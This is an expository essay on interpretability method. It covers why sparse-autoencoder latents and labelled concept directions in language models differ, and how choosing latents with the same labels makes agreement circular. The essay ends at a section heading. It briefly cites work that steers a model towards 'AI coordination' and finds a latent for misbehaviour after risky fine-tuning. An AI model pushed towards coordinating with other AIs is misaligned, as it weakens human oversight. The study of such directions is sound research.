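# Dictionary features and labelled directions: why they differ and how to test for circularity

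## Two ways of finding a direction, and when one cannot confirm the other

Interpretability researchers study what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The vector is often a few thousand numbers long. A common working assumption is that networks represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that an activation's position along a direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call this the linear representation hypothesis and note that some researchers contest it.

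Researchers look for such directions in two ways. They can collect examples with and without a concept and compute the direction that separates the two groups, called a labelled direction. Or they can use dictionary learning, which needs no labels and breaks activations down into thousands of recurring components, called dictionary features. A dictionary feature that matches a labelled direction may not be independent support for it, because in many studies researchers used the labels to choose that feature from the thousands.

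### Directions from labels

The simplest labelled direction is a difference of class means. One runs the model on a labelled set (positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative ones, which do not), records the activations at one layer, averages each class and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, scores a new activation $x$ by its dot product with $v$. The other common method is a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. The probe divides activation space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses $w$, scaled to length one, as the concept direction. The two methods can give different directions because, as *LLM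 Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out, the direction that best separates two classes can differ from the one that moves one class onto the other.

In a small example, each activation consists of two numbers. The positives are (4, 4) and (6, 2), and the negatives are (0, 1) and (2, −1). The class means are (5, 3) and (1, 0), and the difference between them is $v$ = (4, 3). A support-vector machine, a kind of linear probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, gives the direction (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is 0.99, so the choice of method makes little difference for these four points.

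The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a score separates the classes. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Both directions reach 1.0 on the four points, but this means little because both came from those points.

### Directions from a dictionary

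The usual form of dictionary learning is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of thousands. Each unit is a latent. The encoder computes a value for every latent, and the decoder turns those values back into an activation:

$$z_j = \sigma(e_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j f_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A latent therefore has two directions. Its encoder direction $e_j$ sets when it is active, and its decoder direction $f_j$ is what it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both to minimise a loss, which in the formulation that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give in their primer is

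$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lvert z_j \rvert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second grows with the total activity of the latents, so $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest latents. Neither version uses labels. The dictionaries are large. For example, the SAE in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 latents.

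Wu and colleagues detect a concept with a latent's encoder direction and steer with its decoder direction, $f_j$. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha f_j$, where $\alpha$ is the strength, to see how the output changes. Peng and colleagues cite a well-known example in which Anthropic used a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction to make a chatbot bring the bridge into every response. Ablation removes a latent's contribution by setting $z_j$ to zero, decoding, and letting the model continue from the altered activation. "The direction" of a latent usually means $f_j$. One reason, given by Jørgensen and Hansen, is that an encoder direction may reflect more than the signal it detects.

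Suppose an SAE for the two-number activations includes latents A and B, both with bias −1. A's encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0). B's encoder direction is (0, 1) and its decoder direction is (−0.6, 0.8). A takes the values 3 and 5 on the two positives and 0 and 1 on the two negatives. B takes the values 3 and 1 on the positives and 0 on both negatives. Each latent has an AUROC of 1.0, but A's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.8 with $v$, while B's has a cosine of 0.

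### Where the labels come in

This study design combines the two procedures. A researcher computes a labelled direction $v$ for a concept, say sycophancy, and takes an SAE that someone else trained without labels. The researcher then ranks the SAE's latents, either by their cosine similarity with $v$ or by how well they separate the same labelled examples. The researcher reports the top latent as an unsupervised discovery of the concept and treats its similarity to $v$ as confirmation of $v$.

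That SAE was trained without labels, so its latents don't depend on the labelled set. The labels determined which latent to report. Picking one out of 16,384 takes fourteen yes-or-no answers ($2^{14}$ = 16,384), and in this design all fourteen come from the labelled set. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels", and attaching a concept to one of those probes is a supervised step.

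The way the ranking works makes the dependence plainer. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE-based probes on 113 classification tasks and chose the latents whose average value differed most between the two classes of training examples. Leave $\sigma$ aside for a moment, and that difference is

$$(e_j \cdot \mu_{+} + b_j) - (e_j \cdot \mu_{-} + b_j) = e_j \cdot v$$

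So ranking latents by class contrast is, up to the nonlinearity, ranking them by the dot product of their encoder direction with the mean difference. In the small example the formula gives 4 for latent A and 3 for latent B; with ReLU the contrasts are 3.5 and 2, in the same order. A researcher who ranks this way and then reports that the winner's encoder direction lies near $v$ has mostly restated the ranking rule. (Kantamneni and colleagues do nothing of the kind. They want a good detector, and they compare it on test data with probes that work directly on the activations.)

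Results from *AxBench* suggest how much labels can contribute at this step. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a latent from the same SAEs, across four layers of two Gemma models. Choosing the latent whose published text description named the concept gave a mean AUROC of 0.695. Choosing the latent with the highest AUROC on labelled training examples gave 0.917 on the evaluation set. Of the two methods, the SAEs therefore came close to the supervised mean difference, which scored 0.942, only when they used labels to choose the latent. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the first result to shallow descriptions, which language models had written automatically, so the gap between the two methods is not a clean measure of what labels contribute.

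Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) provide a nearly complete example of this circularity in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They ranked latents by four statistical rules, all of which compare activity on contrasting sets of outputs, and then trained linear probes on the same activations. The cosine between latent and probe direction fell roughly exponentially with rank, and the latents with the highest cosines ranked near the top under all four rules. Liu and colleagues read this as a link between similarity to the probe and steering effectiveness. But the rules and the probe used the same labelled contrast, so we would expect them to agree whether or not the probe direction means anything outside that data. Their finding that adding similar latents to the selected ones improves steering does not depend on the cosines, because it is based on separate success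 rates.

The same labels can also be reused. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep only the latents with the largest class contrast, rebuild the activations from those, and recompute the mean difference with the same labels. This is legitimate as engineering. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate of steering towards AI coordination from 38% to 46% at the best setting, over 50 prompts. But a close match between the old and new vectors would be poor evidence for the old one, because the procedure discards most of the information that could have made them differ.

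Holding data back only partly removes the circularity. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, chose their dictionary on reconstruction quality alone, a step they call "essential for interpreting later sparse features as unsupervised read-outs". They then ranked its 1,024 latents against physics labels on one set of events and scored the candidates on another, where latent 640 separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.911. Using a second set avoids the inflated score that would come from testing on the data used for selection. But they still used labels of the same kind to pick out latent 640, so only the training that produced such a selective latent was unsupervised.

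### Identity, corroboration and novelty

A latent that goes with a labelled direction can serve as evidence for three different claims.

Identity is the claim that the latent and the labelled direction are the same variable, meaning that they respond to the same inputs and have the same effect on the model. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) tests something close to this claim when it scores SAE features by their correlation with the outputs of a linear probe. The correlation dropped slightly when the experimenters unbalanced the classes or flipped 5 to 15% of the labels, so the score depends partly on the quality of the labelled data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt identity in general. Its study of answerability (whether a model can tell that a question has an answer) found weak evidence that probes learn specialised directions which combine several more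 general latents, in which case no single latent is the labelled direction. Using labels to pick the latent does not in itself undermine a test of identity. A researcher may use any method to find the latent that best matches $v$, provided the comparison that follows uses fresh data and allows for the number of latents searched.

Corroboration requires more than a match between the latent and $v$. The latent must also have been found without using the labels, because only then is it independent evidence that $v$ captures the concept rather than a quirk of the labelled set. Suppose that the false statements in a labelled set are longer than the true ones. Length is then a confound, a property that varies together with the label, and $v$ will point partly towards length. If the SAE has a latent for length, a search with the same labels may well return it. The two directions would then agree,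 but neither would correctly represent falsehood.

The claim of novelty is that the latent carries information the labels did not. Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on a related distinction between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs. In tasks where SAEs have done badly, such as detecting a given concept, the researcher names the concept beforehand. In tasks where they have done well, the concept is the output, such as finding which concepts predict engagement with news headlines. Labels still affect the result there, because the latents are selected for predicting clicks, but nobody specifies the concept beforehand. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, supports both halves of the argument. Where labels exist, a supervised probe beats the best single latent (for helices, 0.85 against 0.73 on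 F1, a score that combines precision and recall). But automatic descriptions of the latents revealed a motif of kinases (a family of enzymes) that the protein database SwissProt does not annotate.

A latent cannot satisfy both identity and novelty, because a latent that is the same variable as $v$ adds nothing to it. A latent can corroborate $v$ whether it is identical to $v$ or matches it more loosely, but only if its history meets a condition that we cannot check by measuring the latent alone.

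### Alignment and circularity are separate questions

Circular analysis means scoring a result with information that was already used to select it, which biases the score towards success. The angle between a latent and $v$ cannot establish circularity or rule it out. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) provides an example of alignment without selection by the labels. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that fits one dictionary to two models. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method identified a dominant latent for the resulting misbehaviour. The comparison with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, served only as an auxiliary check on that latent.

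| | Selected with the labels | Selected without the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the labelled direction | Top-ranked sentiment latents in Liu and colleagues: class contrast picked them, and they have high cosines with the probe | Latent 14016 in *Delta-Crosscoder*: highest cosine of all latents with the persona directions (0.171 and 0.175) |
| Not aligned | Most lower-ranked latents on the same lists in Liu and colleagues: class contrast picked them too, and their cosines are much weaker | The kinase-motif latent in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*: automatic description found it, and the database has no matching annotation |

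The right-hand column calls for some caution. A cosine of 0.17 is small in absolute terms, and the latent is called "aligned" because of its rank among all the others. The crosscoder latent was found without the persona labels, but the contrast between the two models helped to find it. The kinase entry is inferred from the missing annotation. Without labels for the motif, there is no labelled direction for it, and there is no particular reason to expect a probe for helices to point the same way.

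Latent B from the small example belongs in the lower left cell, the one that misleads people. It separates the labelled examples perfectly, so a researcher who ranked latents by AUROC could pick it. B would not independently support $v$, because the researcher used the labels to choose it, and its encoder direction has a cosine of 0.6 with $v$, so it becomes active partly because of what $v$ measures. But because B's decoder direction is exactly orthogonal to $v$, the researcher could report that a latent unrelated to $v$ also detects the concept, which would sound like strong independent support.

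Each claim therefore needs its own tests. To test whether the latent and $v$ are identical, one measures the angle between $v$ and both the latent's encoder and decoder directions, and compares the best cosine with the best that a search through thousands of latents would find by chance. One then removes $v$ from the activations and checks whether the latent still predicts the concept. If it does, the two are not the same variable. Steering and ablation show whether they have the same effect on the model's output.

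Checking whether a latent corroborates a labelled direction starts with the study's record of which labels, and which directions computed from them, were used to choose the latent, its layer, its sign or its threshold. If any were used, scoring the latent on separate data keeps that selection from inflating the score. A transfer test can go further by trying the fixed latent on labels and formats that were not used in the choice. A small angle between the latent's direction and the labelled one cannot replace either test.

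The residual test matters most for novelty, but in the opposite sense, since something must remain after $v$ is removed. What remains must also hold up on new data, because it can as easily be a confound as a discovery. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) warns that predictive latents can be artefacts or have no causal role, and uses ablation and steering to check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) divides the causal question into necessity (does ablating the latent remove the behaviour?) and sufficiency (does activating the latent alone produce it?). A latent that is supposed to add something to $v$ should pass such a test while $v$ is held fixed.

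## Why a dictionary feature and a labelled direction differ

Even a latent that tracks a concept perfectly will rarely point the same way as the labelled direction for that concept. This is mainly because a difference of class means adds up everything that changes between the positive and negative examples, whereas a latent represents one component of an activation. The two also differ because of how researchers compute labelled directions, how SAEs divide up what they reconstruct, and what the labels mark.

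### The mean difference as a sum over latents

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so the full activation is the reconstruction plus an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

Average this over the positive examples, average it over the negative ones, and subtract. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the same in both averages and drops out, which leaves

$$v = \sum_j \Delta_j f_j + \Delta_\varepsilon$$

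where $\Delta_j$ is the change in latent $j$'s mean value from the negatives to the positives, and $\Delta_\varepsilon$ is the change in the mean error. This holds for any SAE and any labelled set. A poor SAE just has a larger error term.

To see what it does to the cosine, suppose that the decoder directions are orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of length one) and that the mean error is the same in both classes. Then

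$$\cos(f_k, v) = \frac{\Delta_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}}$$

If nine latents shift by the same amount and the rest don't shift, each of the nine has a cosine of 1/3 with $v$. One of them might take the value 1 on every positive and 0 on every negative, for an AUROC of 1.0, and its cosine would still be 1/3. The other eight could be tracking topic, length, tone or anything else that happens to differ between the two groups of texts. With 25 equal shifts the cosine falls to 0.2, and with 100 it falls to 0.1. (How such values compare with chance depends on the number of dimensions, a question for the section on measuring angles.)

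Real decoder directions overlap, and the overlaps add terms:

$$f_k \cdot v = \Delta_k + \sum_{j \neq k} \Delta_j \,(f_j \cdot f_k) + f_k \cdot \Delta_\varepsilon$$

This explains how latent B in the four-point example could separate the classes perfectly and yet have a decoder direction at right angles to $v$ = (4, 3). B's mean value rises by 2, which adds 2 to the component of $v$ along B's decoder direction. Latent A's mean rises by 3.5, and the dot product of the two decoder directions is −0.6, so A's contribution takes away 2.1. Together the two latents account for (2.3, 1.6) of $v$. The remaining (1.7, 1.4), from other latents and from the error, adds 0.1, which brings the component to exactly zero.

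In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared mean differences for 17 concepts with the features of a published dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. The best cosine for each concept ranged from 0.51 to 0.84. If the decoder directions were orthonormal, the best single feature would account for 26% to 71% of the labelled direction's squared length, and the rest of the dictionary and the error would make up the remainder. These figures are for the best match out of many, on one model, and Henry regards the comparison as a consistency check only.

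### A concept and a prompt format

The example for the rest of the discussion has only two ingredients:

$$x = A\,a + F\,f$$

$A$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. $F$ is 1 when the prompt has one format, say question and answer, and 0 when it is plain prose. The directions $a$ and $f$ are orthonormal.

In the labelled set, $F$ always equals $A$. This could easily happen if someone took the positives from a question-answering dataset and the negatives from an encyclopaedia. Every positive activation is then $a + f$, every negative one is zero, and the labelled direction, scaled to length one, is

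$$\frac{a + f}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose an SAE trained on more varied text has one latent for $a$ and another for $f$. On the labelled set, both shift by 1, have an AUROC of 1.0, and have a cosine of 0.707 with the labelled direction. No calculation on the labelled set can distinguish them, because $A$ and $F$ are the same list of numbers there. A researcher who takes the top-ranked latent has an even chance of reporting the one for prompt format.

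The concept latent has a cosine of 0.707 with the labelled direction because the latent represents only the concept, whereas the labelled direction is half format. This is not a defect in the SAE. A higher cosine would mean that the latent also represented the format confound.

### Labelled directions differ among themselves

So far the labelled direction has been a mean difference. The linear discriminant, the simplest probe to analyse, shows why a probe can point somewhere else. It has a formula:

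$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} v$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how the coordinates vary together. When both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other direction gives a higher AUROC.

Take two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class, and let the classes differ only in the first, so that $v$ = (1, 0). The formula gives

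$$w \propto (1, -0.8)$$

which has a cosine of 0.78 with $v$. The second coordinate contains no information about the class, but it shares noise with the first, so subtracting 0.8 of it cancels much of that noise. The standard deviation of the score falls from 1 to 0.6 while the gap between the classes stays the same. For bell-shaped classes this raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The probe is right to use the second coordinate, although nothing about the concept lies there.

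Real activations usually have more dimensions than there are examples, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore add a constant $\lambda$ to each variance on the diagonal before inverting. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for covariance, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction approaches the plain mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance gives (1, −0.4), with a cosine of 0.93. The probe direction for a concept therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, which many papers mention only in an appendix.

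Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect in three language models for the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment. Detection was best with $\lambda$ at or near the average variance, where the AUROC on held-out examples was 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

Henry found a smaller gap on average. He fitted logistic regression (the most common kind of linear probe) and mean differences to the same training examples, for 17 concepts in six models, and scored both at the same layer. Over the 102 concept-model combinations, the mean held-out AUROC was 0.998 for logistic regression and 0.965 for the mean difference, but the median gap was only 0.008. Logistic regression added 0.002 in the 54 combinations where the mean difference reached at least 0.99, and 0.119 in the 22 where the mean difference fell below 0.95. These low scores were concentrated in a few concepts, including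 deception, causation and authorisation. Henry's sentences came in matched pairs, written to differ in the concept and little else, which may be part of why the mean difference did better than in Sadeghi and Becker's data. The probes also had 400 training examples in more than 2,000 dimensions, so they could fit the training data perfectly, and many held-out scores were at the maximum.

Logistic regression and the mean difference also give more similar directions when the classes are easier to separate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the positive and negative examples overlapped more.

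A probe's direction also tends to be less reproducible than a mean difference. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits a dataset in half by topic and compares the directions computed from each half. In one English case, the two mean differences had a cosine of 0.858, and the two sets of probe weights had a cosine of 0.516. If the errors in the two halves are independent and random, each estimate's cosine with the underlying direction is roughly the square root of those figures, or 0.93 for the mean difference and 0.72 for the probe. So a latent lying exactly on the underlying direction would have a cosine of only about 0.72 with a probe trained on half the data. The layer was chosen without regard to the probe's stability, which may have put the probe at a disadvantage.

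The choice of layer can also change a labelled direction. Henry tracked mean-difference directions through the layers of 29 models and found that a concept's direction turned substantially over the layers where it formed, with an average cosine of 0.285 between the first and last of those layers. At a single layer, directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of the eight models he checked, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the turn. A probe from layer 10 and an SAE from layer 14 may therefore disagree simply because they come from different layers.

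The other choice is scaling. Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before they train a probe, so the probe's weights are in different units from the SAE's directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives the conversion, which is to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, the weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.1) in the original units. The cosine between the two versions is 0.77, so without the conversion, a probe could seem to match an SAE direction poorly even if the two directions were identical.

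### Vectors that read and vectors that write

Both vectors in the two-coordinate example are correct, but for different purposes: (1, −0.8) is best for reading the concept out of an activation, while (1, 0) describes how the activation changes when the concept is present. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) draws this distinction for brain imaging. It argues that a linear decoder may give a measurement a large weight to cancel noise, even if that measurement doesn't contain the signal.

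One can convert the first kind of vector into the second. Applying a result of Haufe and colleagues to language models, Sadeghi and Becker multiply a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations to get the probe's pattern. For a linear discriminant, this pattern is the mean difference, up to scale. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by the within-class covariance gives (0.36, 0), which lies along $v$.

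Sadeghi and Becker's steering results fit this account fairly well. They added directions to the activations at strengths chosen to disturb unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that detected the concept best changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than either. They attribute the intermediate direction's advantage largely to having probed and steered with different kinds of text.

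An SAE latent has an encoder direction that reads and a decoder direction that writes, so it is natural to compare probe weights with encoder directions and mean differences with decoder directions. Swapping these pairings creates disagreements unrelated to the concept. A latent with encoder direction (1, −0.8) and decoder direction (1, 0) would match both labelled directions perfectly, but its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.78 with the probe. A latent with decoder direction (0, 1) writes only noise with respect to the concept, but that direction has a cosine of −0.62 with the probe. Someone searching for strong negative cosines could report this latent as a feature for the concept's opposite.

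An SAE's encoder direction is only roughly comparable to a probe. A probe is trained to separate two classes, while the encoder has to divide each activation among thousands of latents. Competition among those latents can move an encoder direction far from any probe for the same concept.

### Splitting and absorption

The SAE's loss does not reward having one latent per human concept, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which trained SAEs depart from that one-to-one match. The paper studies the first letter of a word, a concept with an indisputable definition, in several hundred SAEs.

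Feature splitting occurs when several latents divide one concept among them. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". If two such latents each cover half of the positives at equal strength and neither is active on the negatives, each has an AUROC of 0.75 and, with orthonormal decoders, a cosine of 0.707 with the mean difference. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If accuracy jumps when a latent is added, that latent probably represents another part of the concept. They don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since the parts are easy to find and sometimes more useful than the whole.

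Absorption is harder to notice. Another latent in the same family of SAEs looked like a detector for words starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead and represented the first letter for that word. Its decoder had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its value on the word was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of the probe direction. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from its decoder.

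Chanin and colleagues traced the cause of absorption with a toy dataset of four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. They also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this situation.

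In the running example, suppose that $F$ = 1 occurs only when $A$ = 1 in the SAE's training data. One possible dictionary has a latent for $a$ and a latent for $f$, and their values add up to 2 when the concept and the format are both present. A second dictionary has a latent that writes $a$ but is active only when the concept occurs without the format, and another that writes $(a + f)/\sqrt{2}$ with a value of $\sqrt{2}$ whenever the format is present. Both dictionaries reconstruct every example perfectly, but when the concept and the format are both present, the second dictionary's total activity is 1.41 instead of 2, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

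In the second dictionary, the latent that writes $a$ is never active on the labelled set, where every positive has $F$ = 1. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though its decoder has a cosine of 0.707 with the labelled direction. Its encoder direction, $(a - f)/\sqrt{2}$, is at right angles to the labelled direction. The mixed latent has an AUROC of 1.0 and a decoder cosine of exactly 1. It matches the labelled direction because the concept and the format occurred together in both datasets, so each method mixed them. Training an SAE without labels protects it from errors in the labels, but not from correlations in the text. A researcher who saw an unsupervised feature match the labelled direction could easily mistake this for proof that the direction is the concept.

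### What reconstruction leaves undecided

The sparsity penalty can be reduced in the same way when features are more loosely correlated. If the concept and the format often occur together but also occur apart, an SAE with a spare latent can use it for the combination, which lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41 each time they occur together. If they never occur apart in the training data, a single mixed latent gives the lowest penalty, and separating them would not reduce the loss. The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers strict hierarchies, so the claim about merely correlated features is inferred from the loss and has not been measured.

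A short piece of algebra shows how little reconstruction itself can settle. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, consider a linear autoencoder whose decoder directions are the orthonormal columns of a matrix $W$. It reconstructs an activation as $WW^{\top}x$. Rotate the columns among themselves with a rotation matrix $Q$, so that $W' = WQ$, and

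$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

The reconstruction of every activation is unchanged, but the values of the latents become $z' = Q^{\top}z$. Rotating the weights of a probe on all the latents restores its predictions, but a single latent can change completely. In the running example, replacing $a$ and $f$ by $(a + f)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a - f)/\sqrt{2}$ does not reduce accuracy, but the first latent then tracks $A + F$ instead of $A$.

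This proof applies to an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. With a penalty on the total size of the latents, the two versions of the example receive different penalties. For an activation with the concept alone, the penalty is 1 in the original version and 1.41 in the rotated one. For an activation with both ingredients, it is 2 in the original and 1.41 in the rotated one. Which dictionary has the lower average penalty depends on how often the two ingredients occur together in the SAE's training data.

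Sparsity doesn't always produce a unique answer either. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Both encoders share the same decoder directions, so comparing those directions with $v$ would reveal no difference. They also give conditions under which the latents are nearly unique. Roughly, reconstruction must be good, latents that are active together must point in sufficiently different directions, and they must occur in enough different combinations.

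Experiments by Gupte and colleagues suggest that, in practice, an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its individual latents are less informative. They trained Pythia-160M repeatedly on its own output and adapted an existing SAE to each new generation of the model. Adapting the SAE largely restored its reconstruction accuracy. Probes on all its latents also recovered, but probes limited to the best few latents remained worse than those for a control model trained on real text. The information was still present but spread over more latents.

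### Curved variables and missing concepts

Some variables don't fit on a single direction. Time of day, for example, repeats every day, so a network might represent it as a position on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the latents tiled the circle, each covering one arc. Adding latents could keep reducing the loss until dozens shared the circle.

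Tiling can make the cosine between a latent's decoder direction and the labelled direction misleadingly high. Suppose 24 latents divide a circle into equal arcs, and a label splits the circle in half along the edges of the arcs. The mean difference points to the middle of the positive half, and the nearest decoder direction is 7.5 degrees away, for a cosine of 0.99. But that latent is active on only one twelfth of the positives, so it is nearly useless as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.54.

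Michaud and colleagues found that their SAEs did not tile the shape when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and they leave open which case better describes real networks. If tiling is common, it also leaves fewer latents for rarer features. In one of their simulations, a single curved feature took up so many of an SAE's 100 million latents that the SAE discovered only 3 million features.

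Even without curved variables, a dictionary can miss concepts because it is finite. In the simplest version of their model, an SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most frequent features, and rarer features get no latent. In the decomposition of $v$, a missing concept ends up in the error term or in small shifts of other latents. If the running example's dictionary contained $f$ but not $a$, the format latent would rank first, with an AUROC of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.707. A true concept latent would get the same scores, so the ranking would not show that the dictionary lacked a latent for $a$.

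Which concepts an SAE misses also depends on its random seed, the number that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the latents of each pair one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents, and two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the others.

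Latents that recurred in more of the SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but the unmatched ones were often interpretable too. One was clearly interpretable as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but had no close counterpart in the other SAE. Whether a search for a concept latent succeeds may therefore depend on the seed. Older designs that penalise total activity (as in the loss given earlier) were more stable across seeds than designs that keep only the $K$ largest latents. Repeating the search in a second SAE is an easy check where one exists, although a latent that reappears could still represent a confound in the shared training data.

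### One latent against all of them

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether concepts are missing from an SAE or just spread across its latents, using the protein-structure model Boltz-1. For three kinds of local structure (helices, strands and coils), it compares a probe on the model's activations with the best single latent and with a probe on all 2,048 latents. At the output of the trunk, the part of the model that processes the protein's sequence, the best single latents had F1 scores 0.12 to 0.32 lower than the activation probe. Strands had one of the larger gaps, with 0.51 for the latent and 0.82 for the probe.

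The probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the original probe's F1, so the SAE had kept nearly all of the usable information about local structure, but no single latent contained it. Splitting, absorption and a rotated code would all produce this pattern, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. In a later part of the model, which generates atomic coordinates, the probe recovered about 82%, which suggests that the SAE itself lost more information there.

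A probe on all the latents is as supervised as a probe on the activations. Its success means that a labelled direction can be rebuilt from the dictionary, as the decomposition of $v$ would lead one to expect of any SAE with small errors. It doesn't mean that the SAE discovered the concept. (Whether probes on latents ever beat ordinary probes is a separate question, which comes up with the baselines.)

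### When the label marks something else

The label and the model's variable often refer to different things, although we have assumed so far that they match. When they differ, even a flawless SAE and a flawless probe would give different directions.

Incomplete labels are the mildest case. Jedryszek and colleagues scored helix probes on the same activations against two sets of labels. The F1 was 0.85 against labels computed for every position from the protein's three-dimensional structure, but 0.41 against SwissProt, a database that covers only regions confirmed by experiment. About 90% of the apparent false positives were helices missing from SwissProt's annotations. If such omissions were random, they would put some positives among the negatives, which shortens the mean difference without changing its direction. But annotators don't choose what to study at random, so a labelled direction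 will shift towards whatever distinguishes the proteins they chose.

A labelled direction can also capture a different contrast from the one its label suggests. Henry's dataset paired sentences that express a concept with sentences that were supposed to lack it. Human reviewers found that the negative sentences for moral valence were typically morally bad instead of neutral. The resulting direction runs from bad to good, so he interprets it as an axis between two poles rather than as the presence of the concept. A latent for moral content of any kind would be equally active on both sides, so its shift $\Delta_j$ would be zero and it would contribute nothing to the labelled direction, however well it tracked the named concept. The sentences for causation and deception had a milder form of the same problem.

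Labels taken from the model's own behaviour can have this problem too. Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction for "unknown" by asking three models 4,000 factual questions, six times each. A question counted as unknown if none of the six answers was correct. But the models were free to decline, and in 68 to 92% of the positives they either declined every time or declined at first and then never answered correctly. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the mean difference mostly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. A latent for declining to answer could have a high cosine with it. A latent for lacking the knowledge might also be active on confident wrong answers, which were a small part of the labelled set.

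## How circular selection distorts a result

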